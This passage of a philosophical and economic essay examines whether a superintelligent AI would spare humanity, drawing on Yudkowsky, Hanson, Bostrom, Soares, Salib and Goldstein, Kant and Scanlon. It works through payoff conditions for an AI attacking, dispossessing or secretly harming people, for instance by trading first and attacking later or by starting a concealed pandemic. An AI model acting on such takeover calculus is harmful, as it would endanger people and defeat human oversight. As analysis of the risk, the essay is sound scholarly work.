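If upkeep were 20 chips an hour, the AI would lose by keeping the person at any wage, because even free labour would save it only 10 chips an hour. If upkeep were 8, the AI would lose by paying half a chip per meal but gain by forcing the person to work. Upkeep may also be higher than it seems, because people need food and shelter during the hours they aren't working. For someone who works eight hours a day, upkeep of 4 chips an hour around the clock comes to 12 chips for each hour of work.

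### The fate of working horses

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attacks the argument from comparative advantage using the example of horses, which once did much of the world's hauling but did not move to lower-paid work when cars and tractors replaced them. Ricardo's arithmetic depends on the assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing. It can show that two countries gain when one specializes in hot dogs and the other in buns, but not that a horse's work will always cover the cost of its feed.

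Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligent systems to leave Earth alone. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. A system that had captured all the rest would give up about the same share of its income by letting that light through as the billionaire Bernard Arnault would give up of his $170 billion by handing over $77. But Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. He might pay $77 for a biscuit he really wanted, but not if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the system would gain by leaving people their sunlight only if they could produce more with it than the system could, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that.

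*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Ricardo's theory, each party gains compared with being left alone, so the theory applies only to parties that can refuse to trade, and horses never could. If the dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to make what it was comparatively good at, but the Portuguese might get nothing for their wine. Likewise, in the table's row with an upkeep of 8, the person's work is worth having, but not at the wage they would get if they were free to refuse.

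Economists who expect people to keep their jobs can reply that AI systems would still have work to hand over. That is probably true for a while, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the wage is enough to live on. Dealing with people also uses resources. A commenter on the essay about horses compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. If supervising the person in the example cost the AI more than 5 chips an hour, it would gain nothing from the trade even if upkeep were free. *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that a superintelligence might need less time and fewer resources to kill people than to learn to coordinate with them.

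Salib and Goldstein have a better reply. They argue that the answer depends on which resource the AI system is short of. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it does best by taking over the power stations and letting them "starve in the dark". But if it is short of specialized chips, keeping people alive uses very little of what it needs most, since nobody needs such chips to survive. Salib and Goldstein add that a more powerful system might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, so making a system more powerful could even make trade safer.

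So the argument about horses doesn't always apply. But a system that could build fusion reactors could probably also build chip factories and run them on the energy that people were using. The shortage of chips would then be hard to separate from the shortage of energy, because a kilowatt-hour that kept someone warm could have gone towards making another chip. People would be safe only while something other than energy or land limited how many chips the system could make.

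Another reply is that a superintelligence might care about people a little. A response in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* credits this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who made it in discussions of essays including Nate Soares's "But Why Would the AI Kill Us?" A little concern might be enough, because keeping people alive takes so few resources. Yudkowsky estimates that everyone alive runs on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but he argues that the system would have to *want* to use that energy to keep them alive.

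Horses are some evidence for this reply. A commenter on the essay about them says, without giving a source, that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million, mainly because people enjoy riding. If so, the remaining horses survived because people liked having them around.

### Rulers and bandits

Economists have long studied why strong rulers don't take everything, and how people trade where no state enforces their agreements. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this research to an AI system that wants zinc, gives no weight to human welfare, and is too strong for any government to punish.

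If there are several such systems, people can move some of their production to one that takes less, so each system has a reason not to take too much. If there is only one, people can't escape, but the system still has an interest in future zinc. It can steal everything now, which leaves people with little reason to mine more, or take a share each year and leave them enough to keep working. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything, *s* what it gets each year after that, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing. Taxing is better if:

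*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If stealing yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 a year, taxing is better when the discount factor *d* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects AI systems to meet thresholds like this easily, because people can back them up and they have no natural lifespan.

Thompson assumes that yields fall after a theft because people produce less. The condition implies that if robots could take over the mines and keep *s* at 40, taxing would be worthwhile only if the system valued the future as highly as the present. If the robots could get more than 40, taxing would not be worthwhile however patient the system was. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the system, can't leave, and face a system that cares little about the future. But if people couldn't punish it or leave, a system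 with good enough robots would take everything even if it were patient.

Thompson's last case draws on Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. The system gets only one chance to take what people have, so it has no interest in their future output. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. To get more, the system has to give them something in advance. It will do so if *β*, the value it puts on a later payoff relative to an immediate one, is at least *I*/*E*, where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and *E* is what it gets from trade. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, *β* must be at least 0.8. As the system gets better at managing alone, *I* approaches *E* and the required *β* approaches 1, so even a very patient system stops trading.

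Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, like a factory polluting its neighbours' river. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to cause less damage. This could work if people had something the system wanted, but it is hard to see what they could offer a system that was self-sufficient in every respect.

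Even when these incentives work, they may not give people a life they would want. A ruler that taxes people gives them nothing in return. Thompson extends the argument to slavery and concludes that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for its slaves as far as this increased their output. So a system could have good reason to keep people alive without having any reason to free them.

### What AI systems still need people for

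AI systems are currently far from self-sufficient. Salib and Goldstein note that people own all the computers, so a system can't pursue any goal without using human property. People are also still much better at most work that involves handling objects, such as folding laundry, though Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last very long. They add that training data may be hard to get in some fields, where people could keep an advantage for longer.

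*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues for a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI systems, partly because AI systems depend on people. People maintain the power grids, supply chains and legal institutions that AI systems rely on, and provide their chips and mechanical parts. Under the contract, deleting a qualifying system would be a crime, and each system would own its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers it needed to exist. In return, the systems would pay taxes, answer for their conduct in court and contribute to the economy. Sekatskaya thinks they would mostly keep to the contract, partly because a war would risk wrecking the factories and power stations they need.

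She admits that nothing can guarantee this, and that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work. The terms are also a problem. Sekatskaya wants a system's ownership of its computers to be as secure as a person's right to their own body, which would make the system less afraid of people but also remove the most obvious way of punishing it. Salib and Goldstein rely on being able to fine AI systems and restrict what they do.

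Neither paper measures how much AI systems depend on people. That dependence could remain important even after robots had taken over most of the work. If robots did 95% of the work of making a chip and only people could do the rest, production would still stop without people. To do without people, a system would have to replace them at every such stage.

This kind of dependence protects some people much better than others. Suppose AI systems needed 10 million people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That would give the systems a reason to keep about one in 800 of the people now alive. The workers could refuse to work unless the systems kept their families and everyone else safe. But the systems could offer the workers a very comfortable life in return for not asking what happened to everyone else. People who couldn't work would depend on the workers' loyalty, much as the helpless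 members of Vanderschraaf's society depend on the able ones.

### When attacking pays

The reasons so far all depend on how the value of future trade compares with the value of attacking. If trade is worth *t* a period, the prize for a successful attack is *G*, the chance of success is *p* and the cost of trying is *c*, a purely self-interested system keeps the peace as long as:

*t*/(1 − *d*) > *pG* − *c*

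Suppose trade is worth 5 a period and *d* is 0.95, so keeping people is worth 100. A successful attack would also be worth 100, but an attack has a 0.9 chance of success and the system loses 20 either way, so attacking is worth 70.

| Situation | Value of keeping people | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Trade is worth 5 a period, and an attack has a 0.9 chance of success and costs 20 | 100 | 70 |
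| Trade falls to 1 a period | 20 | 70 |
| Trade is worth 1 a period, and an attack has a 0.5 chance of success and costs 40 | 20 | 10 |

With the original risk and cost of attacking, the system has a reason to keep people as long as trade with them brings it more than 3.5 a period. If trade falls to 1, it no longer has that reason. It has one again if people can raise the risk and cost of an attack, even if trade stays at 1.

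Patience doesn't necessarily help here, although Thompson relies on it. Suppose the prize of 100 is land and power stations that yield 5 a period. If *d* rises to 0.99, trade worth 1 a period is worth 100 in total, but the prize is now worth 500 and attacking is worth 430. A very patient system puts more weight on the trade it would lose, but also on what the land and power stations would yield.

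A system can also trade first and attack later. Suppose that trade will be worth 5 per period for ten periods and then fall permanently to 1, because robots will have taken over most of the work. Trading forever is worth about 52 and attacking at once 70, but trading for ten periods and then attacking is worth about 82.

People who expected AI systems to stop needing them would have a reason to attack first. When Salib and Goldstein discuss laws that only protect AI systems from harm, they compare this danger to a "Thucydides Trap", in which a strong state goes to war because it fears a rising rival. They think contracts avoid the trap because both sides gain from trade, but this works only while both sides expect the gains to last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their game depends on having no fixed number of rounds. If everyone could predict the year human labour would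 become worthless, trust might break down well before then.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to change both sides of the comparison. To keep trade valuable, the law could forbid AI systems from improving at tasks where people are still better, and people could learn skills that complement the systems' own. To discourage an attack, people could build an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a device that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI system seized power. Losing those chips would hurt the system much more than it would hurt people. Such measures might move the figures from the second row of the table to the third, but people would then be relying partly on threats.

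The rights might also backfire, because a system could use its earnings to buy computers, weapons or political influence until it was strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. They still think that contracts reduce the danger overall, because they expect an attack if AI systems can't make them. That expectation is only as convincing as their first table. If people could keep control of such systems, or agree not to build them, granting the rights might create a danger that didn't exist before. And if a system is so powerful that it can attack with almost no risk or loss to itself, Salib and Goldstein say that rights wouldn't protect humans.

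Contracts also do little to prevent harm that nobody can trace. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that a system devoted to making paperclips and about as capable as a person would do better by trading openly than by stealing and risking being switched off. A commenter describes in reply a system that would double its wealth if certain people fell ill and died, and that would have a 40% chance of being caught if it secretly started a pandemic. The right to own property would give this system something to lose, but it might well take the risk anyway, because the gain could still outweigh it.

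The town's water system could send the water elsewhere without attacking anyone. It would risk no defeat and lose almost nothing, so the prospect of losses in war, which protects people in Salib and Goldstein's model, wouldn't protect the town. On the earlier figures, though, the system loses only 0.2 a year by supplying the town. If each year brought a 1% chance of a breakdown that only the townspeople could repair, and the system would lose 30 without the repair, keeping them would be worth 0.3 a year and the system would gain by leaving the water on. That reason to keep them would disappear once better robots had cut the chance of such a breakdown below about 0.7%.

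## Reasons for restraint that reach beyond trade with humans

Suppose those better robots arrive, and the town's water system no longer needs the townspeople or anything people elsewhere could sell it. It may still have to live with other AI systems, with the systems that come after it, and perhaps with powers from beyond the solar system. Several writers think these relationships would give it a self-interested reason to spare people who can do nothing for it.

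Even if these arguments for restraint are right, an AI system's restraint could benefit people in very different ways. The system might keep some of them alive and do nothing more, leave them property that they control, or give them a say in what it does to them.

### Living under the same law

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), asks his readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Hardly anyone would look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. They would want to prosper there without fearing for their lives or belongings. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about whether the locals valued their skills, but would still want the locals to leave their savings alone. Hanson thinks people will be in the retiree's position once AI systems are vastly more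 capable than they are. The argument for expecting those systems to leave people's savings alone goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems with different goals will want to trade with each other and settle their disputes without fighting.
2. To do that, they need a law that protects property and enforces contracts.
3. People own property under the same law.
4. A system that helps to take people's property weakens the law that protects its own.
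5. So AI systems have reason to leave people's property alone, even when people have nothing to sell.

Unlike Hanson, Guive Assadi argues for step 4, in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks violent seizure is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next if it becomes normal. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he applies this argument to killing everyone as well as robbing them.

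Suppose people own 1% of everything and AI systems own the rest. If the systems seized people's property and divided it in proportion to what each system already owned, each would become about 1% richer. A system trying to maximize its expected wealth would refuse to take part if it thought the seizure would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. If people owned only 0.001% of everything, an added risk of 0.001 percentage points would be enough to deter it. So people would be safer the less they owned, as long as seizing their property made the AI systems more worried about losing their own to each other.

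But it might not make them nervous. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that AI systems could coordinate without humans, respecting each other's property and ignoring people's. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between white people, including contracts for the sale of slaves. A planter who bought a slave had no reason to fear that his neighbours would buy him next, because the law distinguished between them in a way that everyone understood. AI systems could distinguish between machines and humans even more easily.

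Hanson allows for this, since he says that people could have a long and prosperous future *if* AI systems keep the peace with them by the same law that they use among themselves. AI systems would probably start out with that law, since they will inherit ours, and replacing a legal system that everyone relies on is risky. But *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will write, interpret and enforce law as well as use it, which would allow them to change it. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), points out that people need general rules because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. AI agents may not have those limitations, so they may need less law and have less reason to value the rule of law.

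There might also be only one dominant AI system. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that one AI could get far enough ahead to control the world, or that several could merge or build a joint successor. Such an AI would have no equals, so a law that protects property among equals would be of no use to it.

A defender of Hanson can reply that AI systems grow old too. A system that helped to rob people might find, five years later, that newer systems no longer consider older ones worth protecting. Young people could similarly band together and take the savings of the elderly, but they don't, partly because they expect to be old themselves. This is a decent reply if AI systems become obsolete and can't prevent it. But young people also love their parents, and they can't avoid ageing by upgrading themselves. An AI system that expected upgrades to keep it level with its successors would have less reason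 to worry about setting that example.

If the argument works, people would do more than survive. Hanson expects their "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place, if not a central one, in a very rich universe, and they would decide how to spend it. But property law wouldn't support anyone who had no savings, or stop AI systems from bidding up the price of land until ordinary savings bought very little.

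The town would do fairly well because it has a written promise, which a court that treated people and machines alike could enforce as a contract. But the court might award the town money instead of the water it needs now that it has scrapped its valves.

### The precedent for whoever comes next

An advanced AI system may one day face something stronger, however strong it becomes. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this point in an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity, a revision of a 2023 letter by James Miller and three co-authors. Because nothing travels faster than light, a system that spread through space couldn't fully control its distant parts, which might develop their own goals. If the system had spared its makers, it would have helped establish a norm against destroying one's makers. Its creations might follow that norm, partly because they would want protection from their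 own creations.

Chakrabarti applies similar reasoning to aliens. They may have picked up decades of radio signals from Earth, so a system that met them couldn't easily hide that people had existed. If it had treated people well, the aliens might be more willing to trust it.

The argument looks strong because sparing people would take so little of the system's resources. Suppose that leaving people alone means giving up half a billionth of everything the system has, which is about the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and that the system puts its chance of meeting a stronger power at one in a million. Sparing people is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything in such a meeting by more than 1 in 2,000.

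The small sacrifice involved in sparing people also weakens the argument. Railton's reasonable agents send a credible signal by cooperating first because they could lose by it. A system that gave up almost nothing to spare people would show very little about how it would treat a rival with a galaxy worth taking, since a treacherous system could easily do the same. At most, sparing people would keep it from looking worse than other systems, and keeping a few thousand people alive for those systems to see would probably be enough.

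A norm that protects the weak also depends on every power suspecting that there might be a stronger one, because a power that knew nobody could ever threaten it would have no use for the norm. The Melians made a similar point when they told the Athenians that Athens might be defeated some day. But a stronger power might dislike the system's restraint toward people. It might regard them as dangerous, since they had already built one superintelligence and might build another. If the system thought a stronger power about as likely to dislike its restraint as to approve of it, the two possibilities would cancel out.

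### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He thinks this is likely because a host could exist in many ways. Our world might be a simulation run by someone else. The universe may be infinite, in which case it presumably contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. A god would also qualify as a cosmic host.

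The host might influence an AI system that it could never reach. Suppose the system wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere. A distant civilization could predict how such systems behave, and decide to make paperclips in its own galaxy only if it predicts good behaviour. The system would then have reason to behave well here to get more paperclips there. Bostrom thinks members of the host could also coordinate by predicting each other's choices, and so arrive at shared norms.

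He is mainly advising people on what to build. He thinks they have reason to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates broadly and respects the host's norms. He expects superintelligent systems to follow those norms if the reasons for doing so are prudential. If the reasons are moral, a system may follow them only if it cares about morality for its own sake.

The host might not want the system to spare people, and Bostrom doesn't say that it would. He lists several ways in which the host might weigh its members' wishes, such as one vote per person or more votes for more powerful civilizations, and people would do badly under the second. He also considers a host made up mostly of AI systems that escaped their makers' control and ended up with the same goal. He says such a host may well prefer that our AI escape too. It would have little reason to punish a system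 for doing what its own members had done.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on assumptions about what advanced AI systems would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike. Bostrom himself notes that some prudential reasons for respecting the norms may depend on uncertainty. A system that became confident it was alone or unobserved would lose those reasons.

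Chakrabarti's letter includes a more direct version, in which the system may be in a simulation its designers are using to test it. If it kills the simulated people, the designers will know not to trust it. Soares, who argued in 2022 against several hopes of this kind, expects a superintelligence to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any test its makers could run. He adds that nobody knows what the owners of a simulation would reward, and that they might prefer a system that was very good at getting what it wanted.

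An AI's fear of a cosmic host would at best give people survival, since a host that wanted them alive might not mind how they lived. One of Bostrom's examples suggests a reason for restraint that could give them more. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, he says, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open even if strong enough to shut it. But that reason comes from the other passengers' wishes, so it doesn't depend on anyone more powerful being on the train.

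### A community of people and machines

In the last of his Uehiro Lectures, Railton predicts that the first superintelligence will be a community of people and AI systems working together, like the scientific community but much larger, rather than a single machine. Its members would think in different ways, so they could catch each other's mistakes. They would also share an interest in preventing any one system from dominating the rest.

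Railton says he is reviving older ideas about diverse and independent sources of judgment. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out why such sources help. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of an AI system that was right 60% of the time would all make the same mistakes, so their majority would be right only 60% of the time. This is why Railton doubts that one superintelligence could match the community by splitting itself into many agents.

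This reason for restraint protects people only if they keep improving the community's judgment. Suppose the AI system is right 99% of the time and each person 60% of the time, all independently. The community should then overrule the system only if at least twelve more people disagree with it than agree. Billions of people could in principle still correct the system, but people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, and a second AI system of a different design might be a much better check on the first. If so, the community would still benefit from diversity but might not benefit from including people.

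As long as people belonged to such a community, they would have more than survival or savings, because the other members would listen to them. Railton doesn't claim the community would last. He accepts that one member might suddenly become far more intelligent than the rest, and that no regulation would be certain to prevent this. He hopes a system that already had cooperative motives would try to preserve them, because a system can't pursue goals it has lost.

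### Hobbes's hope for the sovereign

Railton compares that hope to one of Hobbes's. Hobbes thought that even a sovereign with unlimited power would do better to follow the laws of nature than to rule arbitrarily, because arbitrary rule divides and weakens the society he governs. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that irresistible power confers a right to rule. He ends the chapter worrying that his work may prove as useless as Plato's *Republic*, but he recovers some hope that a sovereign may one day read his book for himself, since it is short and, he thinks, clear.

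Railton admits that this didn't happen, at least in the short run. Sovereigns ignored the advice, exploited and impoverished their realms, and kept provoking rebellions and revolutions.

Those sovereigns had much better reasons to listen than a self-sufficient AI system would. Hobbes says in chapter 19 that a monarch's riches and power come only from his subjects, so a king whose people are poor or weak can't be rich or secure. Kings needed taxes and soldiers, and many still ruined the people who supplied both. The system gets its electricity from its own generators and its labour from its robots, so it would lose nothing if the townspeople became poor and miserable.

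Railton is more encouraged by what he calls popular sovereigns, people who govern themselves. They have abolished slavery and serfdom, extended education and reduced discrimination against women, though he warns that such governments are in danger today. These are real improvements, but it isn't clear that they help Hobbes's argument. Popular governments may have treated people better because those people had gained some power over the government, and the townspeople have no power over the system.

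Another of Railton's arguments applies only to a system that already wants people to flourish. Suppose a kind superintelligence had appeared in 1970 and used all its resources to maximize well-being as experts then understood it. Psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and hardly anyone supported legal recognition for gay couples. The system would have built a world around that mistake. People discovered the mistake because some gay people were brave enough to live openly and others got to know them. So a well-meaning system has reason to leave people free to try things it doesn't approve of, because it may be wrong about what is good for them. Leaving them that freedom would show them a good deal of respect.

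### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Suppose two copies of the same AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They can't communicate, but each knows the other is running the same program on the same information, so they will almost certainly make the same choice. Each therefore has reason to cooperate, since both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, even though neither can affect what the other does.

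The copies needn't be perfect. If the other player will make the same choice with probability *m*, cooperating is worth 3*m* on average and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*). Cooperating is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Some decision theorists reject this argument because neither player's choice causes the other's. Functional decision theory supports it when the two choices come from the same reasoning.

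Suppose two AI systems have arisen on distant planets, each built by a weaker species. Each controls 100 units of resources, and sparing its makers would mean giving up 1 of them. The two systems will eventually meet, and one will be much stronger, but neither knows which. If they reason alike, each can think of itself as choosing a policy for both.

| Policy that both systems follow | Stronger system gets | Weaker system gets | Average |
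|---|---|---|---|
| Spare everyone weaker | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Take from everyone weaker, with no losses from fighting | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Take from everyone weaker, with 20 units lost in the fighting | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Spare weaker AI systems but not one's makers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sparing everyone isn't obviously the best policy. If conquest wastes nothing, a system that cares only about its average outcome does slightly better by taking, because it is as likely to be the conqueror as the victim. Sparing everyone is better if fighting is wasteful, or if the systems prefer a certain 99 to an even chance of 200 or nothing. Bostrom thinks human values favor certainty in this way, since we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. He suspects that AI systems that escaped human control might be greedier.

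The last row is a bigger problem because both systems do better if they spare each other and rob their makers, just as Hanson's AI systems might respect only each other's property. The argument helps people only if deciding to spare them is somehow the same decision as deciding to spare a weaker AI system, and capable systems could probably tell the two cases apart.

AI systems may also not reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a way of choosing can be best by an agent's own standards without helping it acquire resources, so the agents that use it may not end up in charge. Very intelligent agents can also end up fighting each other, because the best choice given their uncertainty may not turn out to be the best one.

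### Soares's objection and the replies

Soares's main objection is that agents who reason by correlated choice cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, not out of friendliness. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, it defects, since the rock would have "cooperated" anyway. Soares thinks that people who build a superintelligence and hope for the best are in the rock's position. They would have built it whether or not it was going to cooperate in return, so it gains nothing by cooperating.

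People could escape this position only by refusing to release a system unless they could tell that it would keep its side of the bargain. A rough guess isn't enough. Suppose they think a system has a 50% chance of giving them half of everything, and they release it because a quarter on average seems better than what they would get from the next one. They would also release a treacherous system that looked the same to them, and it would keep everything. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI system well enough to tell the difference could probably build a trustworthy one instead.

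Critics reply that this argument rules out large shares, such as half the reachable universe, but not very small ones. They think even a system that escaped human control is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what people want. Soares had considered a single star system, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of what could be within reach. He thinks a superintelligence could refuse its makers even that, because by studying them closely it could become sure enough that they had never really checked its intentions. It would need evidence about as strong as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row.

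Others reply that someone besides the humans at risk could compensate an AI for sparing them. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people in some branches may have built AI systems that serve them well. Those people could make paperclips in their branch in return for a paperclip-making AI sparing people in ours. Soares doubts that they would know what to make, since an AI that escaped human control here might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or almost anything else. He also thinks they would get more by spending the resources on their own people. One critic answers that a second galaxy full of happy people adds much less than the first, so people who had done well might gladly give up some resources to protect people in other branches.

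Another suggestion is that the system should follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew which agent it was. Because it could have turned out to be one of the weak, it would have favoured sparing them. Rawls asks people to choose principles of justice in a similar way. But the system already knows that it is strong and wants paperclips, and it isn't clear why, by its own standards, it should set that knowledge aside.

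The critics are right that a very small share could be enough to live on. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, more than 400 times Yudkowsky's estimate of the power everyone alive runs on. But a system willing to give people that much after it had won might not be willing to risk losing for their sake. One critic who expects AI systems to set aside such a share also thinks hundreds of millions of people could die while the systems were taking over.

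## Duties that would not depend on cooperation

Suppose the town's water system wants more land for computing, and the next valley is farmland where a hundred people live. They have never bought water from the system or repaired its pumps, and it has promised them nothing. It has no reason to fear a court, other AI systems or anything beyond the solar system. If it took the fields, the farmers would starve and the system would lose nothing. Any duty it has to them must come from something other than past dealings or future gain.

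The duty might come from the kind of beings the farmers are, from their welfare, or from the need to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. Some people would add that machines owe humans something for having made them.

### Kant and the worth of persons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant bases morality on reason, not on sympathy or advantage. He holds that the moral law binds every rational being, so it would bind a rational machine as much as a human. Under one version of the law, we must treat each person as an end and never merely as a means. For Kant, a person is any being that can set its own goals and act on reasons.

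Kant distinguishes price from dignity. A thing has a price if something else could replace it, whereas persons have dignity, which has no equivalent. A farmer's usefulness has a price in this sense, so his labour is worth less when a robot ploughs better than he does. His dignity is unchanged because it never depended on his labour. It doesn't depend on his strength either. He has a claim on others because he can reason about what to do, and weakness doesn't impair that ability, though it may leave him unable to enforce the claim.

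On this view the system may not kill, rob or deceive the farmers, and it must keep its promise to the town. It also has a duty to help people in need, but Kant leaves agents much freedom over whom they help and how much. If a drought ruined the valley, the system would have to help someone, though not necessarily these farmers.

Another of Kant's formulas, that agents should act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone, protects the farmers less well. Kant thinks a prosperous man who wonders why he should help others can't will a world without help, because he will sometimes need it himself. But a self-sufficient system may never need help. The economist John Roemer's version of the test has the same gap. Roemer says that people who share a lake should each catch more fish only if they would want everyone to increase their catch in the same proportion. That restrains fishers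 who would otherwise overfish the lake, but not a system that could drain it and has no use for fish. A Kantian who wants to protect the farmers should therefore appeal to their dignity.

That appeal has difficulties too. If the system floods the valley to cool its computers, it isn't using the farmers as a means, since an empty valley would suit it better. A Kantian can rightly say that drowning them fails to treat them as ends, but the formula gives less guidance about smaller harms, such as noise or a drier climate. Kantians have also struggled to explain what we owe to infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't reason about duties. A system that thought a million times faster than people might judge that all humans belong in the same group.

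The usual reply is that rationality is a threshold. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, points out that we don't give "more rational" people greater moral consideration than others. If everyone above a certain level counts equally, a far more rational being would have the same moral standing as we do. The farmers can understand a duty and act on it, the capacity that matters most to Kant.

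Sekatskaya is hopeful for a related reason. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI systems have a decent chance of agreeing about them, because both are rational agents who can discover them. But a system that found its makers' instructions contrary to the moral truth would then be obliged to disobey. Disobedience would help the farmers if the town had ordered the system to take their valley. It would be much worse for people if the moral truth did not favour them.

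### Scanlon and the farmland

Contractualism and mutual advantage theory are easy to confuse because both describe morality as a kind of agreement, but the farmland example shows how much they differ.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to act on the agreements that rational parties would reach. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each expects to do better than it would outside. To find the best contract, they suggest using a formula from John Nash to choose the arrangement with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is measured against what it would get without an agreement.

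Suppose the valley has 1,000 plots, each worth 1 unit to whoever holds it, and each farmer needs ten plots to live. Without an agreement, the system takes all the plots, but the farmers can first do 300 units of damage, so the system ends up with 700 and the farmers with nothing. An agreement that leaves the farmers *x* plots gives the system 1,000 − *x*, a gain of 300 − *x*, and gives the farmers a gain of *x*. The product of these gains, *x*(300 − *x*), is largest when *x* is 150.

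| Damage the farmers could do | Plots they keep | People those plots can feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 300 | 150 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a strict mutual advantage theory, then, harmless farmers lose everything and suffer no injustice, because no bargain would have benefited both sides.

Levine and colleagues wouldn't accept this result, since they require contracts to be free of coercion. If bargaining starts instead from the farmers' peaceful possession of the valley, the system has to buy the land or leave it alone. But this outcome depends entirely on the starting point, which bargaining can't justify. The farmers keep their land because of a prior moral judgment that nobody may take it by force.

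Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), includes that kind of judgment. Under one possible principle, anyone with a more productive use for land may take it from people who need it to survive. A farmer can object that she would starve, while the system can object to the opposite principle that it would have fewer computers. Her objection is much stronger, so she can reasonably reject the first principle, and taking the land would be wrong. It doesn't matter that she can't enforce her objection, which would be the same in every row of the table. Scanlon also weighs objections one person at a time, so the system can't outweigh her death by adding up the benefits of a billion slightly faster calculations.

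The test can require helping people as well as leaving them alone. Scanlon argues that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. By that standard, a system with water to spare would have to supply the valley in a drought. The test would also require the system to keep its word to the town, since people who have asked for an assurance and relied on it can reasonably reject a principle that lets the other side break it.

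But contractualism might protect the farmers' lives without protecting their way of life. If the system offered them good food from factories and new homes by the sea, their objection to losing the valley would be weaker, though many would still have one. And if the system wanted the land for AI persons who would die without it, the two sides would have equally serious objections. Contractualists disagree about what to do in such cases, and their test gives humans no priority.

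An AI system can't consult everyone about every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose shortcuts. It could negotiate with the people concerned when a case is new and important, simulate the negotiation when it isn't, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that earlier agreements produced. These shortcuts would save a lot of effort in ordinary life. They are riskier for people with no power, because a system that simulates a negotiation also decides what those people would argue.

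Levine and colleagues say in a note that much of their account would still work with Scanlon's standard in place of mutual benefit. Critics of a related theory, about how people make moral judgments, think the difference matters. *The missing moral content in contractarian models* (Rompikuntla and Shivnekar) argues that strategic self-interest can't explain our judgments about unequal parties without separate standards of fairness. *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* (Malter and Metcalfe) tested two scenarios with a "rational" solution of this kind, and in one of them more than 80% of people judged the outcome that Nash's theory favours to be immoral. *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* (Lloyd) adds that the theory can't easily explain what people think about animals or future generations. Neither can bargain, and the farmers are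 in much the same position.

People could also settle what AI systems owe them by deciding together what roles the systems should play and what norms go with each role. A system that ran a waterworks would then owe its customers whatever a good waterworks owes. That is a sensible way to govern AI while people are in charge of it. But these duties wouldn't cover the farmers, who aren't customers, and a system that had outgrown its role might conclude that the duties no longer applied.

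### Better-off replacements

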